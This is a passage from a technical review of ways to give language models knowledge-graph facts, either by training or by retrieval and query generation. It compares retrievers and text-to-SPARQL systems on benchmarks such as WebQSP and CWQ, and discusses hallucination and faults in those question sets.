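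Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. LoRA and several other methods that limit changes to the weights ended with 78% to 84% accuracy on old facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Freezing the original weights, as LoRA does, doesn't protect the facts in them if the added weights change the output.

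The risk also depends on how much of the graph is new to the model. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article text leading up to a fact and checked whether it could supply the fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, could do this for 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked about the same facts without that text, the two models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of them, or 11% to 12% if they could reason first.

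Training on Wikidata would mostly repeat facts that models like these already hold, though it might make those facts easier to recall. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on facts that PaLM 2-S sometimes got right raised accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after fine-tuning on facts it always got right. Most of the facts in a company's private records, however, would be new to the model, and those are the facts a company is most likely to want to add.

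### The reversal problem

A graph query can run in either direction. The triple (Boris, born in, Ghent) can be used to answer both "Where was Boris born?" and "Who was born in Ghent?" A language model trained on "Boris was born in Ghent" may answer the first question but not the second.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", with the description placed before the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. Training on 30 wordings of each fact didn't help, since all of them kept the same order. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity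 when given the parent only 33% of the time. The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt, which is an advantage for explicit integration.

A fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that swapping two names may produce a statement that doesn't follow. If Boris was born in Ghent, then "Ghent is the birthplace of Boris" follows, but "Ghent was born in Boris" is nonsense. "Who was born in Ghent?" also has many correct answers, so a model's failure to name Boris proves little. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by asking models to name a person from their exact date of birth and other details. Their models scored close to zero, whatever their size, unless the training text had put the details before the name.

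Reversal failures seem to come from word order rather than a failure to understand relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on sentences made from family triples. After reading that A is the father of B, the best models correctly answered who the son of A is in more than 95% of cases, even though the text never stated it. That question needs the inverse relation but keeps A before B. Accuracy was far lower when the question put B first. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, where the training text used both orders.

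This gives developers a practical remedy, because a program can easily write every triple in both directions, as in "Boris was born in Ghent" and "Ghent is the birthplace of Boris".

Newer models have a much smaller gap between original and reversed questions about well-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse, counting only facts it could supply when given the article text. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, models did no worse in reverse, which suggests that they store the link but have trouble recalling it. But these facts came from Wikipedia, and other training text may have stated many of them in both orders, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 could reverse a new fact learned from a single sentence.

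### A comparison of medical models

Training on specialist facts does not seem to reduce hallucination reliably, at least in medicine. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks, counting false statements, faulty logic and claims unsupported by clinical evidence as hallucinations. The median share of responses without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. MedGemma, a medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

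This is only indirect evidence about knowledge graphs. The medical models had trained on medical text, not specifically on triples, and the two groups also differed in their original training and probably in size. To isolate the effect of a graph, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on graph facts and another on the same amount of other text, then compare them. Moiseev and colleagues came closer to this comparison with T5, and the gain on trivia questions was only 2.3 points.

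In the medical comparison, physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing knowledge. Training on more triples would probably do little to prevent those errors.

### No source to check

Even if a model recalls 98.5% of a graph correctly, as Hron and colleagues' best model did on its small training set, a user who reads that Boris was born in Ghent cannot tell whether this is one of the wrong 1.5%. The sentence would look the same whether the model learned it from the graph, picked it up from a web page years earlier or guessed it.

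Hron and colleagues trained further models to detect the errors. Larger, better-trained language models made fewer errors, but these were harder to distinguish from correct answers. Other methods estimate which training examples influenced an answer, but Hron and colleagues considered that running them over all the training data would take too much computation. Even a perfect estimate would show only which examples influenced the answer, not whether the answer follows from them.

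A developer could train the model to cite a triple with each answer. But the citation would come from the same weights as the answer, so it could be wrong in the same way. Someone would have to look up the triple in the graph to check it, and a system that does this for every answer no longer relies only on trained-in facts.

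## How does a model look up graph facts while answering?

A language model can use a graph to answer questions in two basic ways. In retrieve-then-generate, a search program collects triples that seem relevant, and the model answers from them. In query generation, the model writes a formal query, and the database runs it to compute the answer.

### From a question to a few triples

To answer "In which country was Ana's brother born?", a retrieve-then-generate system starts with entity linking, which matches "Ana" to an entity in the graph. The family graph has only one Ana, but Wikidata has many, and if the linker picks the wrong one, the answer can be about the wrong family even when every later step works correctly. Experiments often leave this risk out. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), for example, assumes that the names in each question have already been matched to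 the right entities.

The next step is candidate expansion. The program collects every triple that touches Ana, then every triple that touches the entities it has just reached, and so on:

- First hop: (Ana, brother, Boris) and (Ana, parent, Dora)
- Second hop: (Boris, born in, Ghent) and (Dora, child, Boris)
- Third hop: (Ghent, country, Belgium)

*LSP-RAG* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2026) also lets the search follow triples backwards, so it could get from Boris to Dora. The search was limited to two hops on three of the test sets and one hop on the fourth, and neither limit would let it reach Belgium.

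The family graph is tiny, but in a real one the candidates multiply quickly. If each entity has b triples, then h hops produce up to

b + b² + … + bʰ

candidates. WebQSP is a standard set of 4,737 questions about Freebase that need one or two hops. According to He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, the two-hop neighbourhood of a WebQSP question has 4,252 triples on average, which is about what the formula gives for b = 65. A third hop would add up to 275,000 more, though the real number would be smaller because many routes lead to the same triples.

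The average two-hop neighbourhood is 100,627 tokens long when written out as text, or about 24 tokens per triple. Llama 2, the model He and colleagues used, can take in about 4,000 tokens. OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2 can take in 400,000, so it could read the two-hop graph, but three hops might need more than six million. Irrelevant triples can also make answers worse even when they fit. He and colleagues found that Llama 2 sometimes did better with the question alone than with the graph added, and they suspected that noise in the graph was the cause.

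The system therefore scores the candidates and keeps only the best. The simplest score is the similarity between a text encoder's vectors for the question and the triple. This works well for (Ana, brother, Boris), which shares two words with the question, but less well for (Boris, born in, Ghent), which mentions neither Ana nor a country. *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) tested this kind of search on WebQSP, where it retrieved 94% of the answers one hop away but only 25% of those two hops away.

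Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the scorer a summary of the candidates from the previous hop, so that a triple about Boris could score well once the search had reached him. With LLaMA2-7B as the scorer, removing the summary lowered accuracy on two-hop film questions from 94.9% to 90.9%.

Their system keeps the 20 best triples at each hop. With 65 triples per entity, it would score at most 65 + 1,300 + 1,300 = 2,665 candidates over three hops, instead of almost 279,000. But when it drops a triple early, it also loses every path that runs through that triple. If it drops (Ana, brother, Boris), it may still reach Boris through Dora, but it will have lost the only triple that records that he is Ana's brother.

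Finally, the system turns the surviving triples into text and adds them to the prompt. Some systems write sentences, and others write bare triples or chains joined by arrows, such as "Ana → brother → Boris → born in → Ghent → country → Belgium". Li and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer from the retrieved triples and includes a worked example with an explanation. This encourages the model to use the triples, but it can still answer from parametric memory. Constrained decoding can restrict its output more strictly.

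### How retrievers choose the subgraph

Most retrievers differ mainly in how they score and prune. RoG, G-Retriever, GNN-RAG and SubgraphRAG, four designs from 2023 and 2024, cover most of the options.

Training a retriever is awkward because the question sets include answers but no reliable list of the triples needed to reach them. RoG and SubgraphRAG instead use the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer, which can be misleading. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the WebQSP question "which country was Justin Bieber born in?", whose reference path is (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada). A retriever trained on such paths could learn to look up nationality when a user asks about country of birth.

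RoG (short for "reasoning on graphs"), a system by Luo and colleagues, has a language model plan the route before any search begins. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-7B to read a question and write a relation path, which for Ana would be "brother → born in → country". A search program then starts at Ana and follows only those relations. The plan contains no facts about Boris or Ghent, so it still works if an editor corrects Boris's birthplace.

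RoG writes three plans per question and gives every path it finds to the answering model, which has to sort good paths from bad. To see how much this sorting matters, Luo and colleagues removed the answering model and counted the end of every path as an answer. On Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of harder Freebase questions that need up to four hops, recall rose from 58% to 68%, but precision fell from 58% to 19%. They also tried random paths, which gave a lower F1 than no graph on WebQSP (35.2 against 49.7) but a slightly higher one on CWQ (37.6 against 33.8).

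**G-Retriever.** He and colleagues' system looks for a connected subgraph that is both relevant and small. It ranks entities and triples by their similarity to the question and gives the top k of each a prize, from k for the best down to 1. All the others get zero. It then looks for the connected subgraph S with the highest value of

sum of entity prizes + sum of triple prizes − C × number of triples,

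where C is a fixed cost per triple. Computer scientists know this as the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem, and fast approximate methods exist for it.

Suppose that k = 3 and C = 1, and that the similarity search ranks the family graph like this:

| | Prize 3 | Prize 2 | Prize 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Ana | Belgium | Boris |
| Triples | brother | country | born in |

The chain from Ana to Belgium scores 9, which is 6 in entity prizes plus 6 in triple prizes, minus 1 for each of its three triples. Adding Dora and the triple that links her to Ana would add no prize and lower the score by 1, so the system leaves her out. Ghent has no prize either, but the system includes it because it is needed to connect Boris to Belgium. A plain similarity search could easily miss such a link.

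On WebQSP, this cut the average graph from 100,627 tokens to 610. Besides the text, G-Retriever gives the language model a vector that summarises the subgraph, much as ALIGNed-LLM does for a single entity. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) still uses the prize-collecting step to prepare its graphs. However, the minimum-cost tree is not always the relevant one. In a medical example from *AGRAG* (2025), it contains just two facts about the kidney and would probably lead the model to the wrong answer, "Tumors".

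**GNN-RAG.** Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, have a graph neural network pick likely answers first and then look for the evidence. The network keeps a vector for each entity and updates it from the entity's neighbours:

new vector = ψ(old vector, sum of relevance × message)

The sum runs over the neighbours, ψ is a learned function, and "relevance" measures how well the connecting relation matches the question. In the first round, a strong signal passes from Ana to Boris because "brother" matches the question, while a weaker one passes to Dora. After two more rounds, the signal has reached Belgium. The network then scores every entity as a possible answer, and the system gives the language model the shortest paths from Ana to the highest-scoring entities.

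The shortest path may not be the reason an answer is right. If the graph also contained (Ana, lives in, Belgium), that single triple would be the shortest path, and the model would get the correct answer from evidence that doesn't include Boris.

Mavromatis and Karypis found that a three-round network retrieved at least one correct answer for 88.5% of two-hop WebQSP questions, against 82.1% for RoG. On one-hop questions RoG was ahead, 87.1% to 82.4%, probably because understanding the wording matters more there than searching the graph. For example, the network failed to match a question about who makes the laws to the relation "jurisdiction bodies", which could answer it.

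**SubgraphRAG**, by Li and colleagues, uses a small neural network to score each triple separately and keeps the best, usually 100. It drops the requirement that the triples form a path or a connected subgraph. The network's input is vectors for the question, the subject, the relation and the object, plus numbers that show how far the triple is from the entity in the question.

To compute those numbers, the program marks Ana with 1 and everyone else with 0. In each round, every entity takes the average mark of the entities that point to it. Boris gets 0.5 after the first round, because Ana (1) and Dora (0) both point to him. Ghent gets 0.5 after the second round, and Belgium gets 0.5 after the third. The program keeps the marks from every round, then repeats the process with the triples reversed.

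Scoring triples separately is fast and can pick up evidence that doesn't lie on a single path. But it can leave gaps, for instance by keeping the triples about Ana's brother and Ghent's country while dropping the one that connects them.

Li and colleagues compared all four retrievers on WebQSP. They had GPT-4o label up to 20 triples per question as relevant, which gives a rough measure of how much of the relevant evidence each retriever found.

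| Retriever | How it chooses | Relevant triples found | Answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | follows planned relation paths | 39% | 81% |
| G-Retriever | weighs prizes against size | 33% | 55% |
| GNN-RAG | scores answers, then finds paths | 41% | 82% |
| SubgraphRAG | scores each triple | 87% | 94% |

RoG and GNN-RAG found most of the answers but fewer than half of the triples that GPT-4o labeled relevant. SubgraphRAG had the advantage of retrieving 100 triples per question, although Li and colleagues report that it also led when it retrieved as few as the others.

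The ranking of methods depends on the test. Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers, using the same graph and entity linker for every method. With LLaMA2-7B, G-Retriever scored 69.0% on WebQSP, RoG 64.2% and GNN-RAG 63.4%. On two-hop film questions, RoG scored highest of the three and G-Retriever lowest.

### Writing a query instead

SPARQL is the standard query language for graphs stored as triples, including Wikidata. Leaving out a header that defines the names, the query for Ana's brother is:

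```
SELECT ?country WHERE {
  :Ana     :brother  ?person .
  ?person  :bornIn   ?city .
  ?city    :country  ?country .
}
```

The lines in the middle are the same three patterns as before, and the first line tells the database which blank to report. Many companies instead use databases such as Neo4j, whose query language, Cypher, draws the route with arrows:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: "Ana"})-[:BROTHER]->()
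      -[:BORN_IN]->()-[:COUNTRY]->(c)
RETURN c.name
```

This version finds Ana by name. If the graph contains two people called Ana, it returns a country for each Ana's brother, so the model still has to do entity linking.

In text-to-SPARQL and text-to-Cypher, a language model translates the user's question into a graph query written in SPARQL or Cypher. The query has to use the graph's own entities and relations. Wikidata, for instance, has a "sibling" relation but none for "brother", so a query for someone's brothers needs an extra pattern requiring the sibling to be male.

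Unlike retrieving the triples with the highest scores, running a valid query returns every match in the graph and only results that match all the patterns. The database can also count, sort and filter exactly, while a language model reading a long list may make mistakes.

None of this guarantees that the query matches what the user meant. Suppose the model looks up the birth country of Ana's brother by finding her parent and then that parent's children. In the family graph, this query returns Belgium, which is correct. In a more complete graph, it would also return the birth countries of Ana's sisters and of Ana herself. Similarly, a query that uses country of birth to find nationality gives the right answer for Justin Bieber but would be wrong for many people who have emigrated. Unlike a syntax error, which produces an error message, using the wrong relation can produce a result that looks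 normal.

*SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a recent competition. The system retrieves example questions paired with queries, adds information about the graph's schema, and has GPT-5.2 write a query from these. The competition had 50 questions about DBpedia, a public graph extracted from Wikipedia, and 50 about a private company's graph, each in two languages.

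| Graph and language | SPARQL-LLM F1 | Runner-up F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, English | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| DBpedia, Spanish | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Company, English | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Company, German | 0.81 | 0.62 |

A database runs a valid query exactly as written, so most errors presumably came from queries that failed or didn't match the question. The company graph was probably easier because its schema had only 13 entity types and 30 relations.

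That graph had no documentation, so Smeros and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write extra example questions and queries for it. They ran these queries and discarded any that returned nothing. This removes many broken examples, but it would also keep queries that find the wrong facts and discard correct ones whose answer is "none".

### Graphs built from documents

So far the triples have come from a graph that people maintain, such as Wikidata, or one a program extracted from well-structured sources, such as DBpedia. Many organisations have no such graph, only reports, emails and contracts. A language model can read these and write the triples itself, and the best-known system that does this is Microsoft's GraphRAG. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (Chaudhary, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A model extracts entities and relations from the documents, the system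 groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model summarises each community. To answer a question, the system finds the relevant community and uses its triples and summaries.

Extracting triples from text reverses the process behind the KELM corpus, in which a model turned triples into sentences and sometimes invented details. Extraction can introduce errors too. A model might extract (Boris, born in, Ghent) from "Boris left Ghent, where Dora was born". An answer based on that triple could be false even though the graph supports it. The chance of an error grows with each hop. If 95% of the triples were correct and the errors were independent, a chain of three triples would be entirely correct only about 86% of the time.

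Inconsistent names also cause errors. One document may use "born in" and another "native of", and a query for the first relation will miss facts stored under the second. A model may also merge two companies with similar names into one entity or split one company into two. Curated graphs contain mistakes too, but their schemas limit the variety of names, and editors can correct a wrong triple once for everyone.

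Chaudhary and colleagues compared GraphRAG with two older extraction tools, spaCy and Stanford's OpenIE, on a Shakespeare play and a set of other documents. OpenIE extracted the widest range of triples, but GraphRAG did best on questions about broad themes. GraphRAG's summaries probably help with themes because no single triple describes what a play is about. They also make answers harder to check, since a model has written both the triples and the summary of them. However, GraphRAG keeps links to the source documents, so a reader can go back to the original passage.

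### Speed, cost and traceability

Li and colleagues timed the four retrievers on a single graphics processor, excluding the time to query the graph. On WebQSP, RoG took 948 seconds, G-Retriever 672, GNN-RAG 68 and SubgraphRAG 6. These appear to be totals for the test set of 1,628 questions, because the times roughly double on CWQ, whose test set is about twice as large. If so, RoG needed about 0.6 seconds per question and SubgraphRAG about 0.004. RoG is slow because a language model has to write the plans, while SubgraphRAG can compute the vectors for entities and relations in advance. The difference may hardly matter to a single user, because a large model often takes several seconds to write an answer.

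Longer prompts are slower and more expensive to process. In Mavromatis and Karypis's tests on CWQ, the median prompt had 70 tokens without retrieval, 207 with GNN-RAG and 325 with RoG. Combining the two methods raised F1 from GNN-RAG's 59.4 to 60.4 but lengthened the prompt to 540 tokens. SubgraphRAG's 100 triples would take roughly 2,400 tokens, going by the average for G-Retriever's graphs. But SubgraphRAG calls the large model only once per question, whereas Li and colleagues put the graph agent ToG at six to eight calls.

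In query generation, the prompt contains the schema and examples instead of facts, so it is the same length whether the answer is one country or ten thousand people. A complicated query may still take the database a long time to run. Smeros and colleagues paid less than $3 for all their model calls in the competition, or under 1.5 cents per answer for 100 questions in two languages each.

A query is also the easiest kind of lookup to trace, at least for someone who can read SPARQL, because it shows exactly what the database searched for. With retrieve-then-generate, the saved triples show what the model received but not what it used. Li and colleagues found that 10% to 12% of RoG's correct answers on CWQ were not in the triples it had retrieved, so the model presumably supplied them from parametric memory. The figure for SubgraphRAG was 1%. Part of this gap may reflect SubgraphRAG's larger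 subgraphs, since a set of 100 triples is more likely to contain the answer than a smaller set.

Even when asked to list its evidence, a model can cite things that are not in the graph. Xiaoxin He and colleagues had G-Retriever answer questions about graphs that describe pictures and list the entities and triples that supported each answer. They checked 100 responses by hand and found that 38% cited at least one entity or triple that was not in the graph. The figure was 92% for a baseline that received the graph only as a vector.

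Even a complete and accurate record can fail to fully support an answer. Luo and colleagues give the example of a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. RoG found the right team, the St. Louis Cardinals, and two stadiums, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium, linked to it by the same relation. The model correctly chose Busch Stadium, but nothing in those paths identifies it as the team's home.

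## How much does looking facts up in a graph help?

Graph lookup has made some models' long answers much more accurate. Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, had five models write paragraph-length answers with and without facts from DBpedia, then checked the answers claim by claim. Paragraphs test hallucination better than one-word answers because they have room for many more made-up claims.

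A language model wrote the 850 questions from templates. They call for descriptions, explanations, comparisons, predictions and judgements. One example is "Why did Nixon choose to resign from the presidency in 1974?" For each question, a program collected the DBpedia triples within two hops of the entities it mentions, about 8,200 on average. It then cut these to about 150 by keeping the entities that a random walk from the question's entities visits most often. From these, a retriever gave the model single triples, paths or a connected subgraph, using much the same system of prizes and costs as G-Retriever.

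Two automatic scores split each answer into separate claims and report the share that outside evidence supports. FActScore looks for the evidence in Wikipedia, and SAFE searches Google. GPT-4o-mini did the checking for both. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| What GPT-4o received | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Question and a prompt to reason step by step | 54.3% | 80.1% |
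| Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Paths | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Connected subgraph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

With the subgraph, the share of GPT-4o's claims that failed the check fell by almost half on both scores, from 44.7% to 24.7% on FActScore and from 17.5% to 9.2% on SAFE. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have achieved this by saying less, since its comprehensiveness score rose from 65% to 77%. The best FActScores of the other four models, all smaller, also rose by about 19 to 23 points. Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights, reached 63.7% with the graph, well above GPT-4o without it.

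FActScore may overstate how much the graph helps, because DBpedia's facts come from Wikipedia and FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has a date wrong, a model can copy the error from DBpedia and still pass. SAFE, which uses Google searches, is less affected, although those searches often lead to Wikipedia too. DBpedia could also answer every question in the set, which users can't expect of a graph in practice. Neither score checks whether a claim follows from the triples the model received, so both are closer to measuring correctness than support.

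### When the graph contains errors

Sui and colleagues also deliberately damaged the graph by deleting triples, pointing them at the wrong entities, replacing their relations with wrong ones, or swapping the relations of two triples. In the family graph, a swap could produce (Ana, parent, Boris) and (Ana, brother, Dora).

Models given triples or paths did better than models that reasoned without a graph until about half of the triples were wrong or missing. When the errors were wrong relations, the limit was nearer 40%. Models given connected subgraphs withstood the errors better than those given triples or paths. Sui and colleagues consider errors on this scale unlikely in a graph like Wikidata, whose volunteers keep correcting it.

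The result is encouraging, but it may depend on the topics. A model can ignore a wrong triple about Nixon and answer from parametric memory, but it couldn't do that with a wrong triple about a company's suppliers. The scores are also averages over many claims, so a few wrong triples can cause serious errors without changing the score much.

### Gains on questions with short answers

Most studies use questions with short answers and count how many the system gets right. *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025) reviews nine papers selected from 103 search results in December 2024. In the papers that gave a baseline, using the graph improved the score by 2% to 320%. These are relative gains, so they look largest where the model started lowest. The table converts some of them back into scores. In KnowledgeNavigator and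 ToG, a language model chooses which relations in the graph to follow, one step at a time.

| System | Model | Question set | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | LLaMA 2 (7B) | CWQ | 35% | 63% |
| ToG | GPT-3.5 | CWQ | 38% | 57% |
| KnowledgeNavigator | GPT-3.5 | WebQSP | 61% | 82% |
| KnowledgeNavigator | GPT-3.5 | MetaQA, two hops | 24% | 99% |
| ToG | GPT-3.5 | CREAK (fact-checking) | 89% | 91% |

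Most of these gains are large, but each was reported by the system's own designers, and researchers are less likely to publish a method that failed. RoG's developers also fine-tuned their model, so some of its gain may come from the fine-tuning rather than the graph.

A system using GPT-3.5 correctly answered 34.3% of volunteers' questions about a car manual, which a program had turned into a graph. This is the only result that Wagner and colleagues call unsatisfactory. Its developers blamed complicated questions, similar passages about different car models, and abbreviations. Many companies' documents have the same problems.

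Wagner and colleagues conclude from the scores that graphs make hallucination less likely. That doesn't follow from accuracy alone. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without a graph and then with one:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without graph | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| With graph | 75 | 20 | 5 |

In an invented example, looking facts up in a graph raises a model's accuracy by 15 points but also doubles its number of wrong answers. Its hallucination rate, by Artificial Analysis' formula, rises from 25% to 80%. A real model could behave this way if a page of retrieved triples makes it more willing to answer.

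A short answer also doesn't show what caused an error. As Sui and colleagues point out, when an answer is wrong, the retriever may have found the wrong triples or the model may have made something up, and accuracy counts both the same way. Right answers can also be unsupported, like those that RoG's model seems to have supplied from memory.

### Faults in the question sets

The reference answers are often wrong as well. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets by hand and found that 57% were correct on average. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, and about 30 papers on KG-RAG from 2023 to 2025 used at least one of these two datasets. The samples were small, with 100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from most of the others, so the margin of error is about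 10 points for WebQSP and 6 for CWQ. Even at the upper ends of those ranges, only about 62% of the WebQSP pairs and 55% of the CWQ pairs would be correct.

The faults were of several kinds:

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" | The reference answer is "2005" |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" | The reference answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016 |
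| Incomplete answer | A question about an American actress known for a film she starred in | Only Lindsay Lohan counts as correct |
| Ambiguous question | "What does George Wilson do for a living?" | Several real and fictional people have that name |
| No factual answer | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" | The answer depends on the day and on taste |

Some question sets are accurate but too easy. Zhang and colleagues judged 98.7% of their FreebaseQA sample correct, but GPT-4o could answer 90.4% of the questions in that set without a graph.

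Errors in the reference answers don't necessarily cancel out when researchers compare a model with and without a graph. The systems under test look facts up in an old copy of Freebase. On the question about Peru, a system that finds Humala there gets the point, while a model that names the current president from memory loses it. Outdated answers therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of the graph.

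MetaQA, a set of questions about films, is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues give the share of correct question-answer pairs in their sample as 20% in one part of their paper and 25% in another. KnowledgeNavigator's 99% score on MetaQA therefore shows that it can reproduce what the film graph contains, which is useful, but is weak evidence that its answers are true.

Another problem is exact-match scoring, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches the reference answer, apart from small differences such as capital letters. A WebQSP question about what the Australian dollar is called has "AUD" as its reference answer, so "Australian dollar" is marked wrong. Exact match can also favour models that look facts up in the graph, because a model that has just read the graph's name for something is more likely to use that name.

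### A cleaner set of questions

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement called KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions about Wikidata. For each question, a program started from an entity that has an important Wikipedia article and collected some of its triples. GPT-4.1 judged whether the triples were enough for a clear question that needed at least two hops. If not, it chose which entities to explore next, and the program added more triples. When there were enough, it wrote the question, the answer, a SPARQL query and a list of the triples needed to justify the answer.

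The program then ran the query on Wikidata and kept the question only if the result matched GPT-4.1's answer. If it didn't match, a smaller model tried up to three times to repair the query. This process removed about 30% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of the remaining questions by hand and found 96.3% correct.

They also added a more lenient scoring rule, under which GPT-4o-mini checks whether an answer that fails exact match means the same as the reference answer. The table gives accuracy on the 1,079 test questions under both rules. PoG, like ToG, is a graph agent.

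| Model | Help from the graph | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | none | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | RoG | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | the needed triples | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | none | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o | ToG | 49.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | PoG | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | the needed triples | 82.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 47.4% | 57.0% |

When answers were scored by meaning, giving GPT-4o the needed triples raised its accuracy by almost 31 points. The best retrieval system, PoG, raised it by only 6, about a fifth of the possible gain. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without a graph improved accuracy almost half as much as PoG did. LLaMA 2 with the needed triples beat every system that had to find its own, including those built on GPT-4o, so on these questions finding the right triples mattered more than having a better model.

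The 31-point gain is an upper limit, since the model received the very triples that GPT-4.1 had picked out to justify the answer, with almost nothing irrelevant among them. Scoring by exact match would have made the gain look larger, at 37 points. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 points when the model worked from memory but by only 2 when it had the triples, presumably because it then copied Wikidata's wording.

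### Would plain text do as well?

In Sui and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia passages alone raised GPT-4o's FActScore by 14 points, compared with 20 for the best graph method. Most of the benefit came from having a source to consult. The other 6 points may not be due to the graph's structure, because the graph methods started from a subgraph built around the right entities, and the text method used step-by-step reasoning, which lowered the score slightly in the other tests.

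Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, compared seven graph-based systems with ordinary text retrieval on old novels and medical guidelines, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The systems built their graphs from the same documents that the text retriever searched, so neither side had extra information. These graphs may contain extraction errors and were not curated like Wikidata. The table gives the accuracy of text retrieval and of the best graph system for each task.

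| Task | Novels, text | Novels, best graph | Medical, text | Medical, best graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 60.9% | 60.1% | 64.7% | 66.3% |
| Connecting several facts | 42.9% | 53.4% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Summarising | 51.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% | 67.9% |

Graphs made little difference when the answer was a single fact, probably because one passage usually contains it. They helped most with the novels, when the model had to summarise or to connect several facts. The gains were smaller with the medical guidelines, perhaps because guidelines are already well organised.

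Picking the best of seven systems favours the graph side. Microsoft's GraphRAG did well at summarising novels, but was worse than text retrieval on all three medical tasks, by 12 to 26 points. Its prompts were also much longer, averaging about 39,000 tokens in one mode and more than 330,000 in another, compared with about 900 for text retrieval. HippoRAG2, which had the best graph score on four of the six comparisons, used only about 1,000.

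Finding more evidence did not always lead to better answers. On questions that connected several facts in the novels, HippoRAG, an older system, retrieved 87.9% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5% for text retrieval. But HippoRAG's answers were less accurate, at 38.5% compared with 42.9%.

Xiang and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the share of points in a long answer that agree with the retrieved material. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether answers are supported. They reported it for creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. On the novels, text retrieval scored 49.2% and the graph systems scored between 49.8% and 71.5%. On the medical guidelines, text retrieval scored 36.7% and the graph systems scored between 31.0% and 78.8%. The system that scored 78.8% put about 100,000 tokens in its prompts, and a prompt that long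 is more likely to contain support for any given claim.

### The same facts, trained in or looked up

Very few experiments give one model the same graph facts through both training and lookup and ask it the same questions. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 150 films from MetaQA's graph, using a text listing the film's triples and eight questions with answers. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, which has only 2 billion weights. They then asked it other questions about the same films.

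On questions with a single answer, such as who directed a film, the model scored 0.7% without an adapter and 25.0% with the right one. When the triples were in the prompt, Pulici and colleagues write, the model "reads the answer directly", and adding an adapter made no difference. Training therefore seems to have stored only part of what the model could easily read from the prompt. Exact-match scoring may understate how much it stored, since the adapters scored zero on questions about a film's tags even though 85% of the answers contained a valid tag.

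The trained-in facts also needed a lookup to choose the right adapter. An adapter for another film didn't help, even if the two films had the same director, and choosing an adapter by similarity to the question worked no better than chance. Matching the film's title would usually work, but that is entity linking, the first step of an ordinary graph lookup. But adapters don't lengthen the prompt, and a company doesn't have to send its triples to wherever the model runs.

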